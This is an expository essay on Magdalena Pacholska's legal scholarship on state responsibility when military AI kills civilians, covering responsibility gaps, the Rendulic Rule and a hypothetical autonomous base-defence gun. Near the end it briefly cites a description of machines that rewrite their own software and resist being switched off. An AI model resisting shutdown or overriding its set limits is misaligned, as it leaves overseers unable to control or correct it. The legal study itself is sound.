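# Magdalena Pacholska on the accountability gap in military AI and the responsibility of states

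## The accountability gap and the two kinds of legal responsibility

Magdalena Pacholska is a scholar of international law who writes about military technology and who is responsible when armed forces break the law of war. Her main claim about military artificial intelligence (AI) is that it creates no special obstacle to holding a state responsible for such a breach, even where no court could convict an individual.

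The claim responds to an older worry about weapons that find and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Some weapons can already do this, and future ones may do it in ways that nobody foresees. If such a weapon wrongfully kills civilians, there may be nobody to hold legally or morally responsible. Writers on the subject call this an accountability gap or, as Pacholska does, a "responsibility gap". The legal debate concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed conflicts are fought.

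According to her Asser Institute profile, *Dr Magda Pacholska LL.M*, Pacholska was a legal adviser at the Polish General Command of the Armed Forces, working on the legal side of joint operations between allies. She then joined the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, as a research fellow on responsibility for military AI. The military-law society ISMLLW also lists earlier work at the UN tribunal for Rwanda and at two EU agencies. She later became a post-doctoral fellow at the University of Haifa's Minerva Center for the Rule of Law under Extreme Conditions.

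Pacholska makes her argument in four texts. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) applied the law of state responsibility to mistaken attacks on civilians. According to the Asser Institute (2023), she argued in her 2023 chapter "Autonomous Weapons" that existing law is sufficient to attribute responsibility for the autonomous weapons now in use. In *Neither Criminal Nor Civil* (2023), she examined Russian attacks in Ukraine and what a state owes for violations that no prosecutor can bring to trial. In *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025) examined weapons and intelligence tools that identify people by their faces.

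### How a learning machine can leave nobody responsible

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which is about civilian machines. The paper starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, this principle shows who is responsible. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who relies on it accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

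A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift in an office tower that adapts to how people move around the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs the company money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since it was installed. The error is not necessarily a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. Society could either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

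Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war with the example of an aircraft, run by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its orders were clear. It is hard to say whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong people, and if it learned from experience, they could neither predict nor control what it did. Sparrow compared them to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not choose this target. The machine is not a suitable defendant either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

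Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear full moral responsibility. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can take responsibility for each death. An army could still blame the commanding officer, but that would be unfair.

Sparrow's argument depends on a demanding idea of autonomy, in which the machine really chooses its own targets. Sparrow left open how far any machine could do that, and accepted that if a weapon is "autonomous" only in the sense that it is sometimes unpredictable, the officer is responsible for it, as for an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place. The argument also considers only programmers, an officer and a machine as candidates for responsibility, leaving out the state that sent them to war.

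### Why a criminal court may have nobody to convict

*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, addresses the legal version of the problem. It concerns individual criminal responsibility, a person's liability for a war crime. A crime consists of a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. A machine could perform the act, for example by firing on civilians or on a surrendering soldier. But a war crime normally also requires intent or knowledge, and a machine has neither in the sense criminal law requires. In any case, international tribunals generally try only human beings.

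Prosecutors therefore have to look for the guilty mind among the people involved with the weapon. An officer who deploys it to kill civilians is guilty in the ordinary way. The case is harder when the officer expected a lawful attack, because the officer did not order the killing of civilians and probably did not foresee it.

Criminal law can also hold the officer liable through command responsibility. A superior is guilty if subordinates commit a crime and the superior knew or had reason to know of it but failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch found obstacles to meeting each of these conditions. A machine without intent commits no crime for which its superior could be liable. Commanders have to investigate only once they have alarming information, and it is unclear whether one robot's earlier mistake would count as a warning about every robot with the same software. An attack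 may be over before anyone can stop it, and there is no point in punishing a machine.

Some of this reasoning treats the weapon as if it were a soldier, a comparison Pacholska objects to. According to the Asser Institute, she warned in her 2023 chapter that asking whether weapons comply with IHL, rather than whether the forces using them do, risks blurring the existing rules. But dropping the comparison does not help the prosecution much. The officer then becomes the direct user of a weapon, and an officer who did not foresee the harm still lacks intent.

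It is also hard to hold individuals criminally responsible for attacks with ordinary weapons. In *Neither Criminal Nor Civil*, Pacholska described war crimes in the conduct of hostilities as "notoriously difficult to prosecute", because the prosecutor must prove a state of mind and the court must judge it by the information available before the attack. Part of the so-called AI accountability gap is therefore a general feature of war crimes law. Autonomy adds another reason why an officer may not have known what would happen.

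Human Rights Watch conceded in its report that responsibility could fall "relatively easily" on the state that used the weapon. It set state responsibility aside because it was concerned with personal accountability, which it valued as a deterrent and as retribution for victims. It called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Pacholska agrees that the state could be held responsible, but she objects that Human Rights Watch asserted this without arguing for it. A few other scholars had denied it, arguing that a state does not directly control what a fully autonomous machine does. Her 2022 article supplies the legal argument she found missing.

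### The two-part test for states

State responsibility is a state's legal responsibility for breaching its international obligations. It is neither criminal nor civil liability. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out its rules in the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001. Lawyers widely treat the Articles as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The Articles determine when a state is responsible for failing to meet its obligations in war under IHL, and with what consequences.

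Under the Articles a state commits an internationally wrongful act when two conditions hold:

1. the conduct is attributable to the state under international law; and
2. the conduct breaches an international obligation of that state.

The conduct can be an act or a failure to act. Attribution is the set of legal rules that determine whose conduct counts as the state's own. A commander's conduct counts because armed forces are an organ of the state. Pacholska stresses that the law makes this link, so a claimant need not prove a chain of physical causes from the commander's action to the harm. The humanitarian review Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) also finds that AI does not change the conditions of state responsibility, although it makes attribution more difficult.

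Neither condition refers to anyone's state of mind. According to the Commission's commentary, which Pacholska quotes, only the act of the state matters, unless the obligation in question itself requires a particular state of mind, such as intent.

The duty to verify targets, for example, requires a party to a conflict to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. Rosenzweig and Pacholska call this an obligation of means, not of result, because compliance depends on the effort the attackers made. Suppose the crew of a computer-controlled gun skips a check that it had time to make, and the gun fires on a group of farmers. If nobody knew that they were farmers, a prosecutor may have no war crime to charge. The state is still responsible, because the crew's conduct counts as the state's own and skipping the check breached the duty. The prohibition on attacking civilians is harder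 to apply because lawyers disagree about whether a breach requires intent, and the legality of many mistaken attacks depends on the answer.

As Pacholska points out in *Neither Criminal Nor Civil*, individuals are criminally liable only for selected violations of IHL that they commit intentionally, whereas a state is responsible for every violation. A gap in criminal liability is therefore not evidence of a gap in state responsibility.

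### Weapons that select targets and weapons that change their own rules

How much of the older worry applies to real weapons depends on what they do, so Pacholska separates two classes. An autonomous weapon system (AWS), once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to those of the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense. She uses "fully autonomous weapon system" (FAWS) for a hypothetical learning weapon that can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework. Following a French government position, she adds that nobody could call off its attack.

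Much of the confusion comes from the word "select", which legal scholars often take to mean that the weapon is free to choose whom it attacks. Pacholska says this is incorrect. In military usage, selecting means analysing and evaluating possible targets, and engaging means attacking them. Existing systems select by automated target recognition, a technique that dates from the 1970s. Sensors record an object's heat, sound, radar emissions, shape or path, and software compares the readings with a library of patterns that people have defined. The Dutch Goalkeeper and the American Phalanx, which protect ships, work this way. They identify incoming threats and calculate when to fire, because the threats are too fast and too numerous for a human crew to handle. People decide beforehand what kinds of object the system may fire at, and the system picks out the individual target.

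If that is right, present weapons differ greatly from the machine in Sparrow's example, because their commanders know what category of target they have approved. Machine learning weakens this point. An engineer can specify the speed and heat of a missile, but a neural network learns from examples, and Matthias had already observed that its trainers can test its behaviour but cannot read what it has learned. People still define the category, but they may not know exactly where the network sets its boundaries. The practical effect can be large. Rosenzweig and Pacholska report that facial recognition can succeed more than 99 per cent of the time in ideal conditions, while its error rate on poor images can reach 20 per cent or more.

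Pacholska wrote in 2022 that FAWS did not exist, and that many military experts regarded them as pure fantasy. Whether this is still true in 2026 is uncertain, partly because armies keep much of the relevant work secret. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Kargu-2 drones, which classify objects by machine learning, may have attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to their operators. Such an attack would make the Kargu-2 an AWS, but it would not be enough to refute Pacholska, because a FAWS would also have to alter its own rules beyond the limits its makers set.

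### What Pacholska claims, and what she leaves aside

Pacholska argues in her 2022 article that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility. She grants that some of the technology may cause conceptual difficulties for individual responsibility, and that a state sometimes escapes responsibility after its forces have attacked civilians. But she attributes that escape to unsettled questions in IHL about honest mistakes, and the result would be the same if a human sentry, rather than an AI system, had supplied the wrong information.

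The commander who authorises the use of a present-day weapon links that use to the state. Pacholska thinks this link would hold even for fully autonomous weapons systems (FAWS). But like Sparrow, she doubts that it would always be fair to the commander, and she tentatively proposes that the law treat FAWS as agents of the state.

Pacholska starts from the premise that individual and state responsibility are complementary and apply at the same time, and she takes no position on which is preferable for harm involving AI. She limits the article to ordinary violations of the principle of distinction, the rule that attacks may be directed at combatants and military objectives but never at civilians. She excludes the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians and the old controversy over whether states themselves can commit crimes.

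The article also covers only attribution after the event, not what states must do before they deploy a weapon. Rosenzweig and Pacholska likewise leave out the collection of data for designing and testing facial recognition software. This is a substantial omission for AI, because a fault may enter a system with its training data and go unnoticed in testing. Pacholska notes that an overlooked design failure could make a state responsible under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but she leaves those duties to other scholars.

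## Breach: when a mistaken attack on civilians violates the law of war

A state is responsible for killing civilians only if the attack breached one of the state's obligations. It is unclear whether an attack is a breach if the attackers mistook the civilians for fighters. Pacholska suggests that lawyers have neglected this question because most real mistakes also involve a simpler breach, a failure to check the target. In 2015, for example, a US aircraft struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building under Taliban control. Lawyers commonly treat such an attack as a breach of both the principle of distinction and the duty to take precautions in attack, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to spare civilians.

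The difficult case is an honest and reasonable mistake, in which the attackers take every feasible precaution and sincerely believe the target is lawful, but are wrong.

### The villagers at State Alpha's base

Pacholska illustrates the problem with an invented case. State Alpha is fighting an armed group called Beta on foreign territory. Another state has effective control of Beta, so the conflict is international. Alpha has a base near the front line, guarded by an automated gun system that can fire on people as well as missiles. The system identifies people as threats if they carry a weapon, come within a set distance of the base and show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings or avoiding roads. It is programmed to exclude friendly forces, such as people in allied uniforms.

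One evening Beta attacks a village a few kilometres away. The villagers flee, many of them carrying machetes to defend themselves against the fighters pursuing them. After dark they approach the base through the fields, and the system identifies them as a potential target. Alpha's commander orders lights and audio warnings, but the villagers keep coming. The story then has two endings:

- **Variant I:** The commander asks human sentries to look at the group. They confirm that it is hostile, and the commander authorises the system to fire.
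- **Variant II:** The system is fully autonomous and fires on the villagers without separate confirmation.

The villagers were in fact armed, and they did avoid the roads and ignore the warnings. The error lay in treating these signs as evidence of an attack, so the system did not malfunction in the ordinary sense in either variant.

In Variant I, Pacholska assumes that the commander took every feasible precaution. Alpha has therefore complied with the duty of precautions, and its responsibility depends on whether the attack breached the principle of distinction.

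### Whether a breach requires intent

On the objective reading, a mistaken attack on civilians violates the law of war. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions states that civilians shall not be the object of attack, without mentioning what the attacker believed. The Protocol's list of the gravest breaches, however, refers to "wilfully" attacking civilians. Supporters of the objective reading infer from this difference that the basic rule does not require intent.

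On the subjective reading, directing an attack against civilians already implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake can negate. In 2022, Pacholska found more support for this reading in court decisions and state practice, though she called the support modest.

Her most important authority is the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries set up after their war of 1998–2000. It is one of the few bodies to have ruled on state responsibility for violations of IHL. In 2005 it considered Eritrean shelling that had destroyed Ethiopian civilian property. It accepted that the damage had occurred but found that the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct. This gives the subjective reading limited support, because shells aimed at soldiers can destroy nearby houses, and in the passage Pacholska quotes, the Commission was not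 discussing gunners who aimed at civilians they mistook for soldiers.

She also cites a 2017 case about British arms exports to Saudi Arabia, in which the High Court in London described the principle of distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians". She acknowledges that this remark was arguably not part of the court's reasons for its decision.

Pacholska reads the positions of three governments as support for the view that a breach requires intent. In a 2009 paper on its operation in Gaza, Israel called a commander's intent critical in reviewing compliance with the principle of distinction. New Zealand's military manual says that a decision is not unlawful if a place "honestly believed" to be a military target turns out to be civilian. The US Law of War Manual requires commanders to decide in good faith on the information available at the time. However, only the Israeli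 statement mentions intent, and a rule could take account of honest belief and available information without requiring intent for a breach.

Pacholska concluded that it was "defensible" to say that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the principle of distinction. On that view, Alpha committed no breach in Variant I and is not responsible for the villagers' deaths. She attributed this gap to IHL, not to AI.

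### The Rendulic Rule and the change of 2023

Part of the 2022 argument relied on a rule named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general. While retreating through northern Norway in 1944, Rendulic had the Finnmark region destroyed because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were pursuing him. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge. It held that, given the conditions as they appeared to him at the time, he could honestly conclude that military necessity required the destruction. Under the Rendulic Rule, a court judges a commander on the facts as they appeared to the commander at the time.

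In 2022 Pacholska invoked the rule, assuming it also applied outside criminal trials. A year later, in *Neither Criminal Nor Civil*, she instead limited it to criminal proceedings against individuals. She proposed a different test for state responsibility. It presumes at the outset that the people attacked were civilians. An attack on civilians does not conform to the principle of distinction, whatever the attackers knew or intended. But it is an internationally wrongful act only if the state cannot show that a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, would have classed the target as a military objective.

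Intent no longer matters, and the state now has to justify the attack. This helps claimants considerably, because the armed forces that carried out the attack usually hold the evidence about what a commander knew. A reasonable mistake still protects the state, so the gap described in 2022 remains, but it is narrower because a state that cannot account for its decision is now responsible.

The legal basis for this protection is open to question. The Articles on State Responsibility list six circumstances that excuse otherwise wrongful conduct, including self-defence and necessity, but mistake is not one of them. Any allowance for reasonable mistakes therefore has to come from IHL.

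Some lawyers believe that IHL already contains such an allowance, because states have built the Rendulic Rule into the rules of conduct. The New Zealand and US manuals instruct commanders on how to fight, not courts on how to conduct a trial. When the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands ratified the First Additional Protocol, they declared that commanders have to decide based on the information reasonably available to them. Nasu (2025), who teaches law at the US military academy at West Point, likewise argued in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* that duties in combat depend on the information and resources available at the time. Nasu warned that armed forces lose confidence in the law when outside reviewers judge them by a different standard from the one they were trained to apply.

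This objection counts against confining the whole Rendulic Rule to criminal trials, but it is weaker against Pacholska's test, which also excludes hindsight. The remaining disagreement is about whether an honest but unreasonable belief is enough and who has to prove what. Her later view is more persuasive on the first point, because the New Zealand manual, read literally, would excuse a belief that no sensible officer could have held, although the state would usually still have breached its duty to verify the target.

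The presumption of civilian status is weaker. Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The United Kingdom declared that this applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the duty to protect troops. Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, so the presumption binds them only as far as it is part of customary law.

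Even with the presumption, civilian deaths alone do not establish a breach. Under the 2023 test, a claimant must first show that civilians were the object of the attack, because the separate rule of proportionality governs harm to people near a military target. The state may then still show that its mistake was reasonable. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, omitted the first step when inferring from the harm to civilians in Gaza that Israel's use of AI had violated the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

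### The 2023 test applied to Variant I

Extending a test devised for Russian attacks in Ukraine to State Alpha is an extrapolation, and Pacholska might apply it differently.

The villagers were civilians and the gun system aimed at them, so Alpha would have to justify the attack. It could point out that an armed group had approached a military base at night, near the front line, and had ignored repeated warnings. Two separate sources, the system and the sentries, had identified the group as hostile.

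A claimant could reply that machetes are poor weapons for attacking a defended base and that people fleeing an attack have good reason to avoid roads. If the commander knew that Beta was attacking the village, a reasonable commander would have expected refugees. The outcome would also depend on whether the villagers could understand the warnings, and whether the sentries reached their own view or only repeated the system's report. The example doesn't specify these facts, so the attack in Variant I may or may not have been a breach. If Pacholska's assumption holds and no further check was feasible, Alpha would probably still avoid responsibility.

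The 2023 test makes more difference when evidence is missing. Suppose that nobody can explain why the system identified the villagers as a threat, and that Alpha never tested it on civilians carrying tools or weapons. The lack of evidence would help Alpha if a claimant had to prove intent, but under the 2023 test Alpha would struggle to show that a reasonable commander would have relied on such a system.

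### How much checking the law requires

Because the duty to verify targets is a duty of means, a state can comply with it and still hit the wrong person, or breach it and hit a lawful target. Rosenzweig and Pacholska examine what the duty requires when a state verifies targets with an AI system, in this case facial recognition software.

Such software finds a face in an image, measures its features, converts the measurements into a numerical "faceprint" and compares this with a database. It is most accurate with photographs taken for the purpose. Error rates are high on poor images, such as those where the person is moving or the background is unclear.

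Facial recognition software makes two kinds of error. In a false positive, it matches a face to the wrong person, which may lead to an attack on a civilian. In a false negative, it fails to recognise a person the operators are looking for. Operators can reduce false positives by raising the confidence threshold, the level of certainty the software must reach before it reports a match, but this increases false negatives. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with police mugshots. Amazon replied that the test had used a threshold of 80 per cent, whereas it recommended 95 per cent for law enforcement. Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no public information about the thresholds that armies use.

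The number of people scanned also matters. If the software wrongly matches one civilian in a hundred, a drone that scans a crowd of a thousand civilians and one wanted fighter will flag about ten civilians and at most one fighter. The same error rate is far less dangerous if soldiers already have good intelligence about where the fighter is and use the software only to confirm it.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska suggest that using a tool that is too unreliable may violate a duty of care, and that a mistaken attack based on a false positive would then be indiscriminate. They do not think the law requires perfect accuracy. Their suggestion would extend the inquiry from the moment of the attack to the earlier decision to rely on the tool. Even if a commander had no time for further checks during an operation, the state could still be at fault for having supplied software that did not work in the field.

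It is unclear how unreliable is too unreliable. Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that states have not agreed on an acceptable error rate, and that accuracy measured on one set of test data may not hold on a new battlefield. There are also few statistics on how often human soldiers misidentify targets, so it is hard to say whether a machine does better.

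The spread of such figures may affect the legal standard. According to *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025), AI is making the law of targeting more mechanical and objective. Dorsey's *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) describes this as a danger, because proportionality judgements depend on context that a computer model may not capture. The same concern applies to State Alpha. Facial recognition can help establish who someone is, but the commander needed to know what the villagers were doing.

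### Whether a human has to confirm the target

Pacholska considers Variant II the easier case. She writes that Alpha "quite clearly" did not do everything feasible to verify the target, and therefore breached both the duty to take precautions and the principle of distinction. Attribution determines whether the breach counts as Alpha's own.

Her conclusion is sound on these facts, but the lack of human confirmation alone does not prove it. The duty covers only what is feasible, and the Phalanx system on a warship may have to fire at a missile before anyone could usefully confirm the target. Alpha had more time, since the villagers were on foot and the commander in the example had been able to order lights and warnings. The base also had sentries who could have looked. Those sentries judged wrongly in Variant I, so consulting them might not have saved anyone. But because the duty is one of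 means, Alpha would be in breach for leaving out a worthwhile check, whatever it would have revealed.

In their later article, Rosenzweig and Pacholska treat the value of human confirmation as dependent on what the human adds. They see no legal difference between a drone that attacks when the software reports a match and a unit of soldiers that attacks on the same report without a further check. They put human accuracy in recognising faces at 97.53 per cent, and they argue that if software exceeded this in field conditions, there would be no logical reason to prefer human confirmation. For now, they consider a human check the main, and probably the only, safeguard against false positives.

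A human check can also provide almost no safeguard. Bo cites a *+972 Magazine* report on Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies people as potential targets. One source told the magazine that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a computer's output too readily. If the sentries in Variant I knew that the system had classed the approaching group as a threat, this bias may have led them to see attackers because they expected to see them.

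### Faulty intelligence, technical error and force majeure

Lavender is a decision support system, which supplies information or proposes targets while people decide whether to attack. Pacholska complained in 2022 that legal scholars neglected such AI in favour of weapons that fire by themselves, although faulty or incomplete intelligence is the most common cause of the harm IHL is meant to prevent. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), which she co-wrote, reports that Israeli military officials have acknowledged using AI for intelligence analysis and targeting support.

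Pacholska left open how the law should classify false intelligence from an AI system. It could be a mistake of fact, meaning that the commander held a false belief about the target, or a technical error, as when a guidance fault sends a bomb off course. The classification matters because lawyers traditionally do not regard harm from a technical error as a breach of IHL. The state has to show that relying on the information was reasonable if the error was a mistake of fact, but it may not have to if the error was technical.

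Pacholska saw that states could abuse the second label. She cited UN experts on the war in Yemen, who reported in 2021 that the Saudi-led coalition's investigators often blamed civilian deaths on "technical error" without apparent change in its procedures. HCSS (2025), a policy note, also warns that new terms such as "unintended engagements" may not match established legal standards.

Most false intelligence from AI is better classed as a mistake of fact. A guidance fault occurs after the commander has chosen a target, whereas false intelligence affects the choice itself. The system may also be operating normally when it produces false intelligence, as with software known to produce one false match in a hundred. Pacholska's treatment of Variant I supports this classification, since she considered it irrelevant whether the false information came from a machine or a sentry, provided the commander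 had complied with the duty to verify.

Repeated errors make reliance harder to justify. In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan examined the US military's own assessments of civilian casualties in its counterterrorism campaign. They concluded that the errors formed a pattern and were predictable because the system did too little to learn from them. An individual commander may know nothing of earlier errors that headquarters has on file. Pacholska's 2023 test refers to the information available to a reasonable commander, so its result depends heavily on whether this includes what the rest of the armed forces knew. If it does not, a state could benefit from failing to pass on warnings.

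A state might also plead force majeure, which excuses a breach caused by events beyond its control. In a footnote to her 2022 article, Pacholska wrote that a simple mechanical malfunction of a weapon "is usually considered force majeure", unlike a failure in its design. Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility is stricter than this suggests. It requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply with the obligation. A state cannot rely on force majeure if the situation is due to its own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if it had accepted the risk that the situation would occur. According to the Commission's commentary, however, a state does not lose the excuse merely because it contributed to the situation.

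A sudden mechanical failure in a well-maintained gun might meet these conditions, but one caused by neglected maintenance probably would not. False matches that occur at a known rate would almost never qualify, because the state expected such errors when it chose to use the software. Pacholska describes malfunctions as inevitable in complex systems, which makes it harder for a state to argue that it had not accepted the risk, even if it could not have foreseen a particular malfunction.

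## Attribution: which conduct counts as the act of the state

A state is responsible for a breach only if the conduct behind it was the state's own. When a sentry shoots a civilian, attribution is rarely in doubt, because soldiers belong to the armed forces, which are part of the state. It is less obvious in Variant II of Pacholska's example, in which a fully autonomous gun fires on fleeing villagers and nobody confirms the target. A claimant could connect the shooting to State Alpha through the commander who deployed the gun, the gun itself, or the officials who developed, bought and approved it.

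### The commander who deploys the weapon

Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the conduct of a state organ is an act of the state. Zigane applies this rule unchanged to military AI, so whatever the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armies do with the aid of AI is attributable to their states. Under Article 7, an organ's conduct in an official capacity is attributable to the state even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. If Alpha's headquarters had forbidden the commander to run the gun without human confirmation, and the commander had done so anyway, the attack would still be attributable to Alpha.

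Pacholska therefore considers Alpha responsible in Variant II. The relevant conduct is the commander's decision to use the gun, not the firing itself. IHL places the duty to verify targets on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and she reads this as a duty on people, however independently the weapon operates. She quotes McFarland and Galliott, who argue that people who cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets cannot meet their obligations. On this view, deploying such a weapon is itself a breach, and the breach is Alpha's because the commander is an organ of the state.

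McFarland and Galliott's condition is too strict if it requires certainty, since soldiers also misidentify people. It is more plausible if it requires only good reasons to expect lawful results. A commander would struggle to give such reasons for a weapon that can rewrite its own rules.

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022), Boutin also concludes that AI leaves no gap in state responsibility, but she thinks attribution needs more care. It is usually clear which human conduct led to a breach, but with AI it may not be, because an operator can be formally in charge of a system without being able to influence what it does. She argues that in such a case there may be no conduct by the operator to attribute to the state.

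Pacholska bases attribution on the conduct of the people whose decisions shaped the outcome. If a soldier uses object recognition as an aid but can also see the target, the relevant conduct is the soldier's. For an air defence system in automatic mode, it is the conduct of those who activated the system and set its limits. When a system recommends targets faster than an operator can assess them, the decision to adopt and deploy it may be the better basis. All these people work for organs of the state, so the state remains responsible even when the relevant conduct occurs higher up the chain of command.

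Boutin requires that human conduct caused the breach or contributed to it, whereas Pacholska requires no proof of causation. The difference does not affect Variant II, because the gun would not have fired if the commander had not deployed it. It could matter where dozens of people each made a small decision about a system and none of them clearly contributed to the error.

### Whether the state must control the machine

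A few scholars doubt that a state is responsible for what a fully autonomous machine does. Castel and Castel, in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2016), wrote that victims might face a "difficult or even an impossible task" in attributing to a state the acts of machines no longer under its effective or operational control. They made the point in one sentence of an article mainly about machines more intelligent than people, and cited Article 8 in support.

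Article 8 concerns people outside the state's organs who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, such as the members of an armed group. Courts disagree about how much control this requires. As Zigane explains, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, requires effective control, meaning that the state directed or enforced the violations themselves. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control, such as a role in organising or planning the group's operations. Zigane expects the stricter test to become extremely difficult to meet when an armed group uses AI, because the technology makes it harder to show who directed a violation.

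Alpha's commander, however, is an organ of the state under Article 4, so a claimant does not have to prove that Alpha controlled the commander. The commander's loss of control over the gun does not help Alpha either, because the decision to deploy it came first, and that decision may have been wrongful precisely because nobody could control the weapon.

Castel and Castel's argument is stronger for machines that nobody chose to use in an attack. Their article describes machines that rewrite their own software and resist being turned off. If such a machine began killing people when nobody had deployed it as a weapon, there would be no commander's decision to attribute to the state, and a claimant would have to rely on earlier decisions to build it or connect it to weapons.

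### The proposal to treat a weapon as a state agent

Pacholska thinks the commander's conduct is legally sufficient, but she finds relying on it unfair in some cases. Suppose a fully autonomous weapon is so complex that its users can hardly understand it. It has passed its legal review, and the commander uses it in a situation that resembles the test conditions in every relevant respect, but it malfunctions and kills civilians. Pacholska argues that as long as the state's responsibility depends on the commander's wrongdoing, the commander would have to face disciplinary or even criminal charges.

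She therefore asks whether a state could simply be responsible for the weapons it fields. International law has no general rule making states responsible for their objects, only special regimes. Under the Outer Space Treaty, for example, a state that launches an object into space is liable for damage the object causes to another state.

Pacholska looks for a general rule in the concept of an agent. The Articles on State Responsibility do not use the word, but the International Law Commission's commentaries on them often refer to a state's "organs or agents" without defining the term. She takes a definition from the International Court of Justice's 1949 advisory opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*. The Court understood an agent of the UN to be anyone, paid or unpaid, whom one of its organs had charged with carrying out or helping to carry out its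 functions: "in short, any person through whom it acts".

Pacholska accepts that the Court had human beings in mind, but she sees nothing in the definition that would prevent applying it to objects. Lawyers could then read Article 4 as covering "organs or agents". A fully autonomous weapon would be an agent, and its attack on civilians would be an act of the state whether or not the commander was at fault. The rules for organs would apply with the necessary changes. If those rules include Article 7, a weapon that departed from its programming would still be acting for the state, like a soldier who disobeys orders.

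She offers this as a proposal for future law and notes that nobody has used the approach in practice. She expects little resistance from states, since they would only be accepting responsibility for their own property. She denies that the proposal would make machines moral agents or subjects of international law, or that machines could themselves be accountable. The word "agent" would apply to machines only within the law of state responsibility.

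### Objections to the proposal

The most direct legal obstacle, which Pacholska acknowledges, is the Commission's commentary that a state has acted only if one or more people did something or failed to do something. But Article 2 of the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) refers only to "conduct consisting of an action or omission", so a court could accept the proposal without contradicting the Articles. However, Pacholska takes the word "agents" from the same commentaries that require a human being, and she does not explain why a court should follow them on one point and not the other.

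The 1949 definition is also weaker support than it appears. It refers to "any person", and the Court gave it in answering the UN General Assembly's question of whether the UN could claim compensation from a state for an injury to a UN agent. The Court was not deciding whose wrongdoing the UN had to answer for. The Commission later used the definition in its articles on the responsibility of international organisations, so this objection is not fatal. A more serious difficulty is that Pacholska would apply the definition to objects "whether powered by AI or not". A rifle could then be an agent too, and the law would no longer distinguish between acting through someone and using something.

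Boutin considered a similar idea for highly autonomous systems of the future, but based it on Article 8. She found it problematic because it implies that AI systems are independent agents with some degree of subjectivity, which indirectly supports giving them legal personality or moral status. She would rather preserve the role of humans in the law of state responsibility. Pacholska's disclaimer answers part of this concern, since the law often gives a word a special meaning for a limited purpose. Article 8 also requires instructions, direction or control, and a state may be unable to show any of these for a weapon that has changed its own rules. Pacholska avoids this problem by using Article 4.

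Adapting the rules on organs would raise further questions, and Pacholska calls for research on them. For example, enemy hackers might take over Alpha's gun and turn it on the villagers. A soldier's conduct counts as the state's only when the soldier acts in an official capacity, but a gun has no private capacity. Without another limit, Alpha would be responsible for its enemy's attack.

The commander also probably does not need this protection. A finding against Alpha does not convict anyone of a crime. A commander who expected the weapon to work would normally lack the guilty mind needed for a war crime, and Alpha could change its own disciplinary rules if they were too harsh. A commander who used an approved weapon under the conditions for which it had passed its tests may not have breached any duty. In that case the commander bears no unfair burden, but there is also no wrongful conduct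 to attribute to Alpha, so Alpha is not responsible by this route. Pacholska presents her proposal as a fairer way to establish responsibility that the state already bears, but here it would have to create new responsibility.

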